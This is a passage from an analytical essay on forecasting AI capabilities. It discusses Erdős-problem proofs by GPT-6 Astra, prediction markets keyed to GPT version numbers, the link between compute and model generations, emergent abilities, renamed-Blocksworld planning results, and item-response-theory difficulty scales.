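The 2025 limits come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the limits for the open problems come from Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). A larger budget doesn't guarantee a better score. The best entry in the 2024 main competition scored 55.5% on the private tasks, while the best entry on the public leaderboard, with about a thousand times the budget, scored 53.6% on the semi-private tasks. Under the 2025 limits, the winning team solved 24% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

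The last test in the table shows most clearly how the budget changes the answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. There are no known answers to compare with, but the checker is about as reliable as any, so extra attempts can only help.

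With one attempt per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 and four other models settled none. Epoch AI then ran Astra again on most of them, with larger budgets and various set-ups. Across all attempts, it settled five:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
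| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official score counts two problems, 74 and 126, which Astra evidently solves reliably. Astra also settled problem 1, which dates from 1931, during the official run. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the test program calculated the cost at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. At Astra's actual prices the solution cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score. With a limit of $500, the official score would have been at least three.

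The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. Most of the extra money went on failures. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without settling any. With at most five attempts per conjecture, these failures can't show that any particular one is out of reach, but Astra's average success rate across the 56 is probably below 2%. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) still gives the official score as 3% because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol.

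By 29 October, people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from one OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom had warned about such announcements, citing the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies publish their successes but not their failures. To calculate a success rate from the release, a forecaster would need to know how many problems OpenAI's model had tried, how many times, and at what cost.

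## Markets that use the GPT number as a calendar

Some forecasters use a future model's name as a deadline. They predict that GPT-6 will solve a problem, without specifying a year. The A::B market did this with GPT-5, and one trader there placed an order "just in case there's no GPT-5". The meaning of the name can also change while a forecast is open, as ARC Prize's leaderboard rules did.

### Which GPT will beat AlphaGeometry?

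AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, combines a language model with a program for geometric deduction. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Manifold's *Which, if any, GPT-n will outperform AlphaGeometry merely via prompting, by 2030?* offers the models from GPT-4 to GPT-9 as answers, plus "None". It has four main rules:

- The answer is the lowest-numbered GPT that scores above 25, which means at least 26.
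- The model can't use special scaffolding. It gets the problem in its prompt and has to give the solution in its first answer, though it may write a chain of thought before that.
- A fine-tuned version of GPT-n (one with further training) counts as GPT-n.
- If the architecture changes so much that the question no longer applies, the market is void.

The table below shows the prices in January 2025. The third column gives the running total. The last column divides each price by the overall total minus the prices of earlier models. For GPT-6, that is 21 / (99 − 26), or 29%.

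| Model | Price | This model or an earlier one | Chance if all earlier ones fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 26% | 21% |
| GPT-6 | 21% | 47% | 29% |
| GPT-7 | 12% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-8 | 12% | 71% | 30% |
| GPT-9 | 12% | 83% | 43% |
| None | 16% | 99% (rounding) | |

The cumulative probability passes one half at GPT-7. But apparently only three people had traded, and the identical prices for GPT-7, GPT-8 and GPT-9 suggest that nobody had thought much about those models. For GPT-9 to win, OpenAI would have to release five new numbered models in about five years, and the first four would have to fail. A price of 12% for that seems far too high.

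The rules also conflict with the title. "Merely via prompting" suggests an ordinary model, but the fine-tuning rule lets someone train an old GPT only on olympiad geometry. The lowest number wins even if that model passes later, so a fine-tuned GPT-4 that passed in 2028 would displace a GPT-5 that had passed in 2025. Strictly, any answer except GPT-4 could be overturned until 2030.

It isn't clear where o1 belongs either. The creator of Manifold's *How much will gpt-4.5 inference cost?* believed that o1 was GPT-4o with additional reinforcement learning. If so, a pass by o1 should count for GPT-4, though a trader who bought GPT-4 at 7% probably didn't have o1 in mind.

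It is unclear whether anyone has run the test under these rules. The 30 problems are public, so a model may have seen solutions, and the rules don't specify who should grade a proof written in ordinary prose. Results from other competitions suggest that recent models would pass. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on recent mathematics competitions, reports that they scored below 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes an expanded version of that test, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. That exam has only six problems, and not all of them are geometry, so the score doesn't settle the market. If GPT-5.5 did pass, whoever resolves the market would still need to decide whether it is a fine-tuned GPT-5 or a new model that fits none of the listed answers.

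### Five new Project Euler problems

The website Project Euler publishes problems that combine mathematics and programming, each with a single number as its answer. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) solve more than 2* covers the first five Project Euler problems published after the model's public debut. Their solutions cannot have been in the training text, which avoids the issue with AlphaGeometry's test set.

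The "next major release" is the next OpenAI model that meets at least one of three conditions:

1. OpenAI's staff consistently call it "GPT-4.5" or "GPT-5".
2. A credible source estimates that its training took more than 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation).
3. More than 70% of the market creator's Twitter followers consider it the successor to GPT-4, if the creator holds a poll.

The model gets up to three attempts at each problem, with three hours of computing time in total for those attempts. Answers cut off by a network error don't count. The first public document or comment that describes an attempt at all five problems determines the result.

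Taken literally, the definition refers to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released at the end of February 2025, but traders don't seem to have read it that way. A week before that release, the market's probability was 45%, according to Manifold. In December 2025, the market was still open at 63%, and the discussion was about GPT-5. One commenter wrote that GPT-5 had solved around half of the most recent problems, but that these didn't count yet because they were all older than GPT-5.

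Several other markets use the same definition. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy*, about a set of graduate-level science questions, resolved "yes" on 28 August after a trader pointed to GPT-5's performance. Someone had earlier asked whether o1 qualified. Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 70% accuracy* was still open in April 2025, although GPT-4.5 had been out for more than a month. In practice, GPT-5 seems to have counted as the next major model after GPT-4.

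For the Project Euler market, this choice probably decides the answer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems that could run code. GPT-5 at its high setting succeeded in 58.0% of its attempts on 28 problems, some published before its release and some after. If it had a 58% chance of solving each new problem and got one attempt at each, it would have about a 65% chance of solving at least three of five. Three attempts at each would raise that chance. A version of GPT-5 in a scaffold that could submit several answers and learn whether each was right succeeded 79.2% of the time on 24 problems. At that rate, the chance of solving at least three of five is about 94%.

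GPT-4.5 would most likely have failed. It was not a reasoning model, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model released a month later, succeeded in only 15.2% of its attempts in Holmes and Schmitt's data. At that rate, a model with one attempt per puzzle would have about a 3% chance of solving at least three of five puzzles.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate*, a market on the software-repair test SWE-bench, had the same difficulty. It was still trading at 75% in November 2025. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that GPT-4.5 scored only 38% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of that test.

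Project Euler adds about one problem a week, so the first five problems after GPT-5's release were probably all public by the end of September 2025. The market was due to close on 2 January 2026, and it is unclear how it resolved. The average of 58% doesn't show how it resolved, because those five problems may have been unusually easy or hard.

The rule about the first public report is also risky, since it favours whoever publishes fastest. Takeda (2026) reports in *I had Fable 5, Opus 4.8, and GPT 5.6 Sol solve difficult* that GPT-5.6 Sol got a very hard problem wrong in about 10 minutes at its medium setting and right in about 20 at its high one. These were single runs, but a forum comment based on the medium setting would decide how the market resolves, even if a careful study appeared the next day. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that details such as tool configuration can make a model look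 weaker than it is. The time limit could matter too, since Claude Opus 4.8 took 168 minutes to produce one correct answer to the same problem, which would have left it 12 minutes for any further attempt.

### What counts as a generation

GPT numbers used to track training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. OpenAI increased it by around 100 times with each whole number, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of training text, so increasing both tenfold takes 100 times the compute. The 2021 forum rule ("GPT" in the name and at least ten times the parameters) therefore described about the same step.

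If C is a model's training compute and C₄ is GPT-4's, the hundredfold rule gives

generation = 4 + ½ log₁₀(C / C₄).

GPT-4.5 fits this formula well. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* puts its compute at about ten times GPT-4's, which gives 4 + ½ = 4.5. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes an OpenAI engineer as saying the team was aiming for "another 10x jump". But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, so the formula would give it a number below 4.5.

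Epoch AI attributes the reversal to a change in training methods. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the post-training that follows. The methods behind reasoning models made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training match the results of $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and data than it had. Epoch AI also suspects that GPT-4.5 was an attempt at a "GPT-5".

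| Model | By name | By release order after GPT-4 | By compute | By the 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | Not a GPT | First, if it counts as major | About 4, if it is a tuned GPT-4o | Fails on the name |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Half a step | First or second | About 4.5 | Size unpublished |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5 | Second or third | Probably below 4.5 | Probably too small |
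| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | A version of GPT-5 | Depends on whether GPT-5.1 to 5.5 count | Unclear | Size unpublished |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-6 | Depends on the same choice | Unclear; a full step needs 10,000 times GPT-4 | Size unpublished |

Forecasters can now use the 2021 rule only to rule models out. They can guess a model's size from its price, and GPT-4.5 cost 10 to 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o. But that comparison is with GPT-4o rather than GPT-4, and a company can set any price regardless of a model's size.

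A compute rule is better justified in theory, but it has to specify which compute counts. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and by that measure GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably used more. Thresholds can also be hard to apply when a model falls close to them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training on the old trend. On the same trend, GPT-4 would be at about 10^25 and GPT-4.5 at about 10^26, which is the limit in the Project Euler market.

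Forecasts that use a model's name to mean a level of compute have the same problem. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* predicts a slowdown once training runs reach the level of compute it associates with GPT-5. The product called GPT-5 used less compute than that, so a reader in 2025 could not tell whether the forecast had started to apply.

A model's name is the easiest definition to check, provided the rules allow for small changes. Manifold's *When will OpenAI release GPT-4.5?* accepted "GPT4.5o", or a name like "Orion" if OpenAI still referred to the model as GPT-4.5. But OpenAI can give the name to whatever it wants. In February 2025, a month after the AlphaGeometry prices above, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5 would be a system that included o3, in a statement reproduced by Thompson. OpenAI released GPT-5 as a family of models and a router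 that chose between them. Someone who had bet on GPT-5 in January was probably thinking of one very large model. Even the name was uncertain. Prices listed beside Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a model with a name containing the string "GPT-4b"* that month implied only a 32% chance that OpenAI's fifth major model would have "GPT-5" in its name.

Identifying models by release order still requires someone to decide which releases are major. One option is to accept the company's own description. Manifold has a market on OpenAI's model numbers that counts any model OpenAI advertises as its flagship. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI calling Astra "our next major model" before its release, which would have been enough for Astra to count as major. Another option is to require a lead over competitors. FutureSearch's *By what date will OpenAI release a model that is widely regarded* requires first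 place on most major benchmarks for at least four weeks. This measures ability, but a much-improved model would not count if a rival released a better one in the third week.

Whole numbers are also a coarse unit, since a prediction that "GPT-5" will do something could be wrong in August and right the following March without the whole number changing. In Holmes and Schmitt's data, the success rate rose from 58.0% for GPT-5 to 65.2% for GPT-5.1, 80.7% for GPT-5.2 and 88.8% for GPT-5.4, though the sets of problems differed and GPT-5.4 ran at a higher setting. They also estimate how long the fastest human solvers take on problems that each model solves half the time. That figure rose from 0.56 hours for GPT-5 to 4.28 hours for GPT-5.4 in about seven months.

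### From a generation to a date

OpenAI has recently released new GPT numbers faster than growth in training compute would suggest. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 came 13 months after GPT-5. Epoch AI says that the compute of the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes log 100 / log 5, or about 2.9 years. If each new number stood for a hundredfold increase, then counting from GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 would have been due in early 2026 and GPT-6 around the end of 2028.

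Turning a forecast by generation into one by date requires two sets of numbers. Write qₙ for the chance that GPT-n is the first GPT to solve the puzzle, and Fₙ(t) for the chance that OpenAI has released GPT-n by date t. Then

P(solved by t) = the sum of qₙ × Fₙ(t) over all n.

All the figures in this table are invented, for a puzzle that GPT-6 can't solve:

| Model | First to solve it | Released by end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 |
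|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-7 | 30% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-8 | 40% | 5% | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-9 | 15% | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| None of these | 15% | | | |
| Puzzle solved by then | | 20% | 48.5% | 68% |

For the end of 2028, the sum is 0.30 × 90% + 0.40 × 50% + 0.15 × 10% = 48.5%. A forecaster who is 70% confident that GPT-8 or an earlier model will solve the puzzle should therefore give slightly less than even odds that a model will solve it by then. The formula assumes a model solves the puzzle on its release date, so it needs an allowance for the time until someone runs the test.

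It also assumes that a model's ability doesn't depend on when it comes out, which is doubtful. According to Epoch AI, many people expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A GPT-5 released then would have lacked the reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024, so the delay changed what the name referred to. Suppose GPT-8 has a 30% chance of being first if it comes out by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance if it comes out later. Its overall chance is still 40%, but it now contributes 0.50 × 30% = 15 points to the 2028 figure instead of 20, and the total falls to 43.5%.

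Converting a date into a GPT number requires guessing how the company will name its models. Someone in August 2025 who expected a puzzle to be solved in mid-2027, and expected another 29 months between numbers, would have predicted GPT-5 or a later version of it. GPT-6 came after 13 months, so the same date now corresponds to GPT-6 or later, and the forecast by generation is wrong even though the forecast of the technology hasn't changed.

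A forecast by generation is useful to someone deciding what to do when a particular model arrives, such as a company planning to switch to it. It can also test a theory about what more compute does, if the GPT number still tracks compute. A school or regulator that needs to know how much time is left needs a forecast by date, which will be settled on schedule even if OpenAI abandons its numbers. However, a forecast by date mixes technical progress with commercial decisions about when to release a model.

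### When another model gets there first

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Decoder, its developers said the model was unrelated to GPT-5 and that they had no plans to release it in the coming months. A question about when AI could do this therefore had its answer in July 2025, but a question about which GPT-n would do it first stayed open.

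Traders' expectations about model names can change a lot while their expectations about the company hardly move. In May 2025, traders in Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* gave OpenAI a 59% chance of having the leading system at the end of that year, the o1 family 51%, and the GPT family 20%. In April 2026, traders in the version for the end of 2026 gave OpenAI 55%, but the o1 family had fallen to 10% and the GPT family had risen to 47%. Much of that change probably came from OpenAI merging the two lines under the GPT name.

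Google DeepMind had a 39% chance in the later version. If it or another rival solves a puzzle first, a market limited to GPTs continues, and its price understates the chance that someone has solved the puzzle. In the invented example, a GPT has a 48.5% chance of solving the puzzle by the end of 2028. If rivals had a 40% chance and the two were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.515 × 0.60, or about 69%. But developers use similar methods and copy each other's advances, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and the true figure is probably between 48.5% and 69%.

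The simplest way to write such a question is to ask when any publicly available model will pass the test, and to ask separately which company and model will be first. The 2021 bet that GPT-7 would handle the multiplications in a tax return combines these questions. A model with another name may already be able to do the multiplications, but the two sides can't settle their $1 bet until GPT-7 exists.

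## How much one solved puzzle says about general capability

Most people who bet on whether a model will solve a puzzle hope to learn something broader, such as how capable models are in general or how fast they are improving. In late 2022, when others were predicting what GPT-4 would fail at, the blogger nostalgebraist declined to join them because he thought they would learn nothing that general from the answers.

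### The Morse code argument

*gpt-4 prediction* described a tempting prediction, that GPT-4 would not understand Morse code. The prediction looked safe because neither earlier GPT models nor ChatGPT could do it. The piece expected models to learn Morse code at some scale, but found no reason to think this would happen after GPT-4 rather than with it. It argued that the result would imply nothing about the forecaster or GPT-4, whether or not the prediction came true.

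Much of his evidence came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks that researchers published in 2022 to test language models of different sizes. He drew three findings from it:

- As models grew, scores on some tasks rose smoothly, scores on others stayed at zero and then jumped, and some stayed level above zero.
- Whether a model seemed to have an ability depended heavily on which task the testers used to look for it.
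- Even on a single well-defined task, irrelevant details of the wording could decide whether a large model succeeded.

The only reliable rule he saw was that a larger model usually does better and almost never does worse, which doesn't predict when a model will solve a given puzzle. He also distrusted the winners of forecasting contests, because if enough people guess, some will be right by luck and others will credit them with insight. For example, if 100 people each make five predictions no better than coin flips, about three will get all five right.

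This is a good argument against reading much into one correct guess. It is weaker against a forecaster who gives probabilities for fifty puzzles, since luck rarely produces a good record over that many puzzles. It also assumes that the prediction isn't connected to any broader claim. Taelin predicted that GPTs would fail at A::B because he had a theory about transformers, so their success counted against the theory. Taylor had no such theory, but she said in advance that a success might raise her estimate of the speed of short-term progress by a factor of 1.6.

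nostalgebraist offered a broader prediction instead. GPT-4 wouldn't be very useful, and for at least a year businesses would use it for roughly the same kinds and amounts of work as GPT-3. He deliberately left this loosely defined. Later he added that OpenAI expected dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and 2024, and that, a few edge cases aside, either that projection or his prediction would come true, but not both. OpenAI's revenue did grow dramatically, so by his own test he was wrong. His question was more important than Morse code, but without the revenue test people could have argued for years about what counts as roughly the same kind of work.

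### What one success can refute

Puzzles are easy to run, a program can check the answers, and one genuine success refutes any claim that language models can't solve them. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, describes a recurring pattern: someone claims that language models will never do a certain thing, and the next version does it. As late as 2020, some people in the field argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals".

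A failure is much less informative than a success. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the theory that transformers can never solve a certain puzzle. If the theory is false, they think the next model has a 40% chance of solving it. A success would reduce the theory's probability to zero, while a failure would raise it only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 63%.

Solving A::B refutes only the claim that a model couldn't solve it. The result doesn't show how far beyond A::B the model's limit lies. To learn more, we need to know how performance on the puzzle changes as models improve, and whether models that solve it also solve other tasks.

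### Sudden jumps

The hardest BIG-bench tasks to forecast are those on which scores stayed at zero and then jumped. Wei and colleagues coined the term "emergent abilities" in 2022 for abilities that seem absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). Many readers concluded that nobody can forecast these abilities. If GPT-3 and GPT-4 both score zero on a puzzle, their scores don't indicate how GPT-5 will do.

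Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps depend heavily on how testers grade the answers. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) summarizes their finding that the same results can jump under one measure and rise smoothly under another.

An invented example shows how this works. A puzzle takes 20 steps, one wrong step spoils the answer, and errors are independent. Five models, each larger than the one before, get 10 percentage points better at a single step each time:

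| Model | Correct single steps | Correct full solutions | Likely score on 50 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59% | 0.003% | 0 |
| B | 69% | 0.06% | 0 |
| C | 79% | 0.9% | 0, perhaps 1 |
| D | 89% | 9.7% | about 5 |
| E | 99% | 82% | about 41 |

If a tester counts only full solutions, the first three models fail, the fourth does poorly, and model E comes close to mastery. Counting correct steps instead gives a straight line, so the tester could have predicted model E's score from the first three models. The same arithmetic applies to long Tower of Hanoi solutions.

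*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested models on multi-step problems in Korean. Weaker models scored close to zero, and then scores rose sharply. The researchers fitted a regression to the weaker models' results, leaving out the top five models, and used it to predict the stronger models' accuracy at each step. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last. In one group of problems, the last step is a simple division, which is hardly a new ability. The paper therefore suggests that the apparent emergence came from errors accumulating over earlier steps.

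A jump in all-or-nothing accuracy still matters even when it can be explained. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that people often care about the all-or-nothing result in the end, and that it isn't clear whether a smoother measure can predict it. Someone who needs a completed Sudoku, for example, has no use for one with two wrong digits. Predicting the result is easy in the table above only because the number of steps is known and the errors are independent. On real multiplication problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell faster than independent errors would imply.

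For algorithmic puzzles, Schaeffer's side still seems to have the more useful advice, because the steps are known and a program can check each one. Someone testing a model on the Tower of Hanoi can record where it made its first wrong move as well as whether it reached the end. This is harder with ARC tasks, because finding the rule doesn't break down into countable steps.

### Attempts to predict the threshold

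OpenAI tried to predict one such result for GPT-4. Its 2023 technical report describes using smaller models' results to forecast GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, the programming problems from the Codex paper. The forecast covered only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" points out that this restricts the method to tasks on which today's models already have some success. The method would exclude most puzzles people bet on, because they usually choose ones that models can't solve yet. In the invented example, model A would have about a 0.5% chance of solving the puzzle even once in 200 attempts.

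More attempts can help measure very low success rates. "Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics" describes a method called PassUntil, which measures even tiny success rates and uses them to predict how likely a larger model is to solve a given instance. The number of attempts needed grows quickly as the success rate falls. Model B would need about 1,700 attempts per success on average, and model A about 38,000. This is affordable for short puzzles and a small model. In Waugh's tests, however, one GPT-5.2 attempt with tools cost $9.74. At that price, one success for model B would cost more than $16,000 on average.

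Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the jump in performance earlier by fine-tuning smaller models on the task, which makes the jump appear at a smaller scale, and fitting a formula to how far it shifts with the amount of training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models jump at 1 unit of training compute after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of a puzzle, at 3 units after 1,000 examples, and at 9 units after 100. If the pattern continues, they will need 27 units after 10 examples and 81 after one. The forecaster has to decide how many training examples an ordinary prompt is equivalent to, and choosing 1 instead of 10 triples the estimated compute.

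Fine-tuning may also teach a small model to solve only puzzles of the sizes in its training data, as happened with multiplication in Dziri's fine-tuned GPT-3. The model's jump in performance may then be weak evidence of when an untuned model will learn the general method.

Other research cited in the same review suggests that a model's abilities correlate more closely with its pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, than with its number of parameters. Abilities often emerge when loss falls to a certain level, according to this research. This is another reason to distrust the estimate of 400 trillion parameters for multiplication. But pre-training loss wouldn't have helped much in forecasting o1's abilities, because its gains came largely from later training.

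*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, reports a finding that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. Chance may account for part of the difficulty. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared small models whose training started from different random settings. The same ability appeared at different points in training, and at the smaller sizes some models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned to do so. Larger models acquired abilities earlier on average, but chance still affected exactly when. The study counts an ability as present once the correct token is the model's top choice. This all-or-nothing rule can make a gradual change look sudden, but it can't explain why otherwise identical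 models differ.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, claims to predict when an ability will emerge during a single training run by watching for an internal change that precedes it. In a test designed to mislead this method, the simple warning sign appeared in all 10 runs in which the ability could not develop, while a stricter combination of signs gave no false alarms. The results cover only small models and abilities whose precursors researchers already know. Nobody seems to know what internal change precedes solving a 20-symbol A::B string, so the method can't yet be applied to the puzzles people bet on.

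### Blocksworld with the names changed

Even with an accurate date for one puzzle, we learn little about general capability if the success doesn't carry over to related tasks. One direct test is to change a puzzle's words and keep everything else the same. PlanBench, a set of planning tests from 2022, does this with Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that Apple's researchers also gave to models. It contains 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take between 2 and 16 actions, and a version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which the same problems use unrelated words. For example, one object can "feast" another. Ordinary planning programs ignore the names, so one called Fast Downward solved every problem in both versions in a fraction of a second.

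Language models did much worse when the names were changed. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report that GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the plain problems and 4.3% of the renamed ones when the prompt contained a worked example. Without the example, it solved one of 600 renamed problems. Among models without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B did best on the plain problems, at 62.6%, but none reached 5% on the renamed ones. The models also ranked differently on the two versions. With a worked example, GPT-4 came fourth of ten on the plain problems but had the best score on the renamed ones.

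"LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux" objects that the renaming made the problems needlessly hard by working against ordinary English, and that a version with random strings would be nearly incomprehensible to people too. So a failure could reflect trouble with reading rather than planning. Valmeekam and colleagues had already tested part of this explanation by giving GPT-4 a dictionary that translated the strange words back. GPT-4 then solved 10% of the problems, still far below its score on the plain versions, even though language models translate well.

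Then OpenAI released o1-preview, which solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the renamed ones and 37.3% of those with random strings. The forum post's author had called failure on renamed blocks the strongest evidence that larger models wouldn't learn to reason generally. The author then added a note at the top saying that the new results should move people significantly towards the view that language models can.

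That seems a reasonable response, though other results from the same research show how much o1-preview still couldn't do. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger Blocksworld problems, which take at least 20 actions. When the researchers gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognized 27 as impossible and produced a complete plan, which had to be wrong, for 54. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a fuller version of the study, also tested the smaller o1-mini. Its score fell from 56.6% on plain Blocksworld, similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, to 3.5% on the version with random strings, so its training to reason had not made its success on the plain problems carry over.

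Later models keep much more of their performance. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and a program checked every plan. The models had no tools. The last column below gives the renamed score as a share of the plain one:

| Model | Test | Plain | Renamed | Share kept |
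|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | PlanBench, 600 problems | 34.3% | 4.3% | 13% |
| o1-preview | PlanBench, 600 problems | 97.8% | 52.8% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | Eight kinds, 360 problems | 20 solved | 0 solved | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Eight kinds, 360 problems | 205 solved | 152 solved | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Eight kinds, 360 problems | 245 solved | 231 solved | 94% |

GPT-3.5 solved nothing in either version, while the best conventional planner solved 234. The shares from the two tests aren't directly comparable, because the problems and the ways of renaming them differ. Still, they suggest that solving a problem can mean different things for different models. If Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a problem, one could usually conclude that it would also solve a renamed version, but one could hardly conclude the same from GPT-4's success on a Blocksworld problem.

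Gemini may have recognized some of the renamed puzzles from their structure and remembered how to solve them, but its results are strong evidence that it could work from the rules. Its chain of thought regularly identified four of the eight kinds, including Blocksworld, and never the other four. If recognition explained its success, renaming should have hurt it more on the kinds it didn't recognize, but it solved 7 fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the kinds it recognized and from 141 to 134 on the others.

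GPT-5.4's low score in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this progress. GPT-5.4 alone solved only 33.3% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0%. But GPT-5.4 also averaged about 28% on the paper's four PlanBench tasks, compared with 76.6% for the smaller GPT-5-mini, most likely because GPT-5.4 ran with little or no reasoning. The answers were also judged by GPT-5-mini, whose scores for GPT-5.4's Mystery results differed by up to 6 points when it judged them three times. A checking program would have avoided this variation.

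GPT-5.4's score rose to 100% when a planning program did the search. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) found a similar gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 66.3% of Mystery problems alone and 96.7% when it wrote the rules as a logic program for a solver. So if a test allows such tools, a high score on renamed problems doesn't show that the model itself can plan.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the terms in Blocksworld. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the ordinary names to 40.0% with all of them replaced, although every shortest plan stayed the same. The model never refused to answer, but it made more badly formed and illegal moves. The researchers could estimate the length of the shortest plan very well with a decades-old formula that doesn't depend on the names. But how hard a model finds a puzzle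 depends on its wording as well as its structure, so testers have to measure difficulty on the models themselves.

### One scale for many tests

Statisticians have a standard way of measuring ability and difficulty together, called item response theory. It gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, and chooses the numbers that best fit the observed results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to AI models and whole benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is

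success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty))).

When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope a determines how quickly the score changes around that point. If all slopes are equal, the expected score depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. This simpler version is called the Rasch model (*Artificiality's First Exam*, 2026).

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model has to take every test, because overlaps in which models took which tests connect the results. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the formula fitting the scores equally well, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to zero. On their scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The public index uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5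 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

The best models' ability has grown by about 0.55 units a year, so the formula can also produce dates. Suppose a new puzzle has a slope of 4 and GPT-5 solves 10% of its instances. The difficulty is then

2.65 + ln(0.90 / 0.10) / 4 = 3.20.

That is 0.55 units above GPT-5, or one year of progress. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the best model should solve half the instances in August 2026 and 90% of them in August 2027.

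This date depends on a difficulty that nobody knows exactly. If the tester uses only 20 instances, a model with a true success rate of 10% can produce quite different results:

| Solved by GPT-5 | Chance of this result | Estimated difficulty | Best model reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 9% | 3.00 | March 2026 |
| 2 of 20 | 29% | 3.20 | August 2026 |
| 1 of 20 | 27% | 3.39 | December 2026 |
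| 0 of 20 | 12% | No upper limit | No date |

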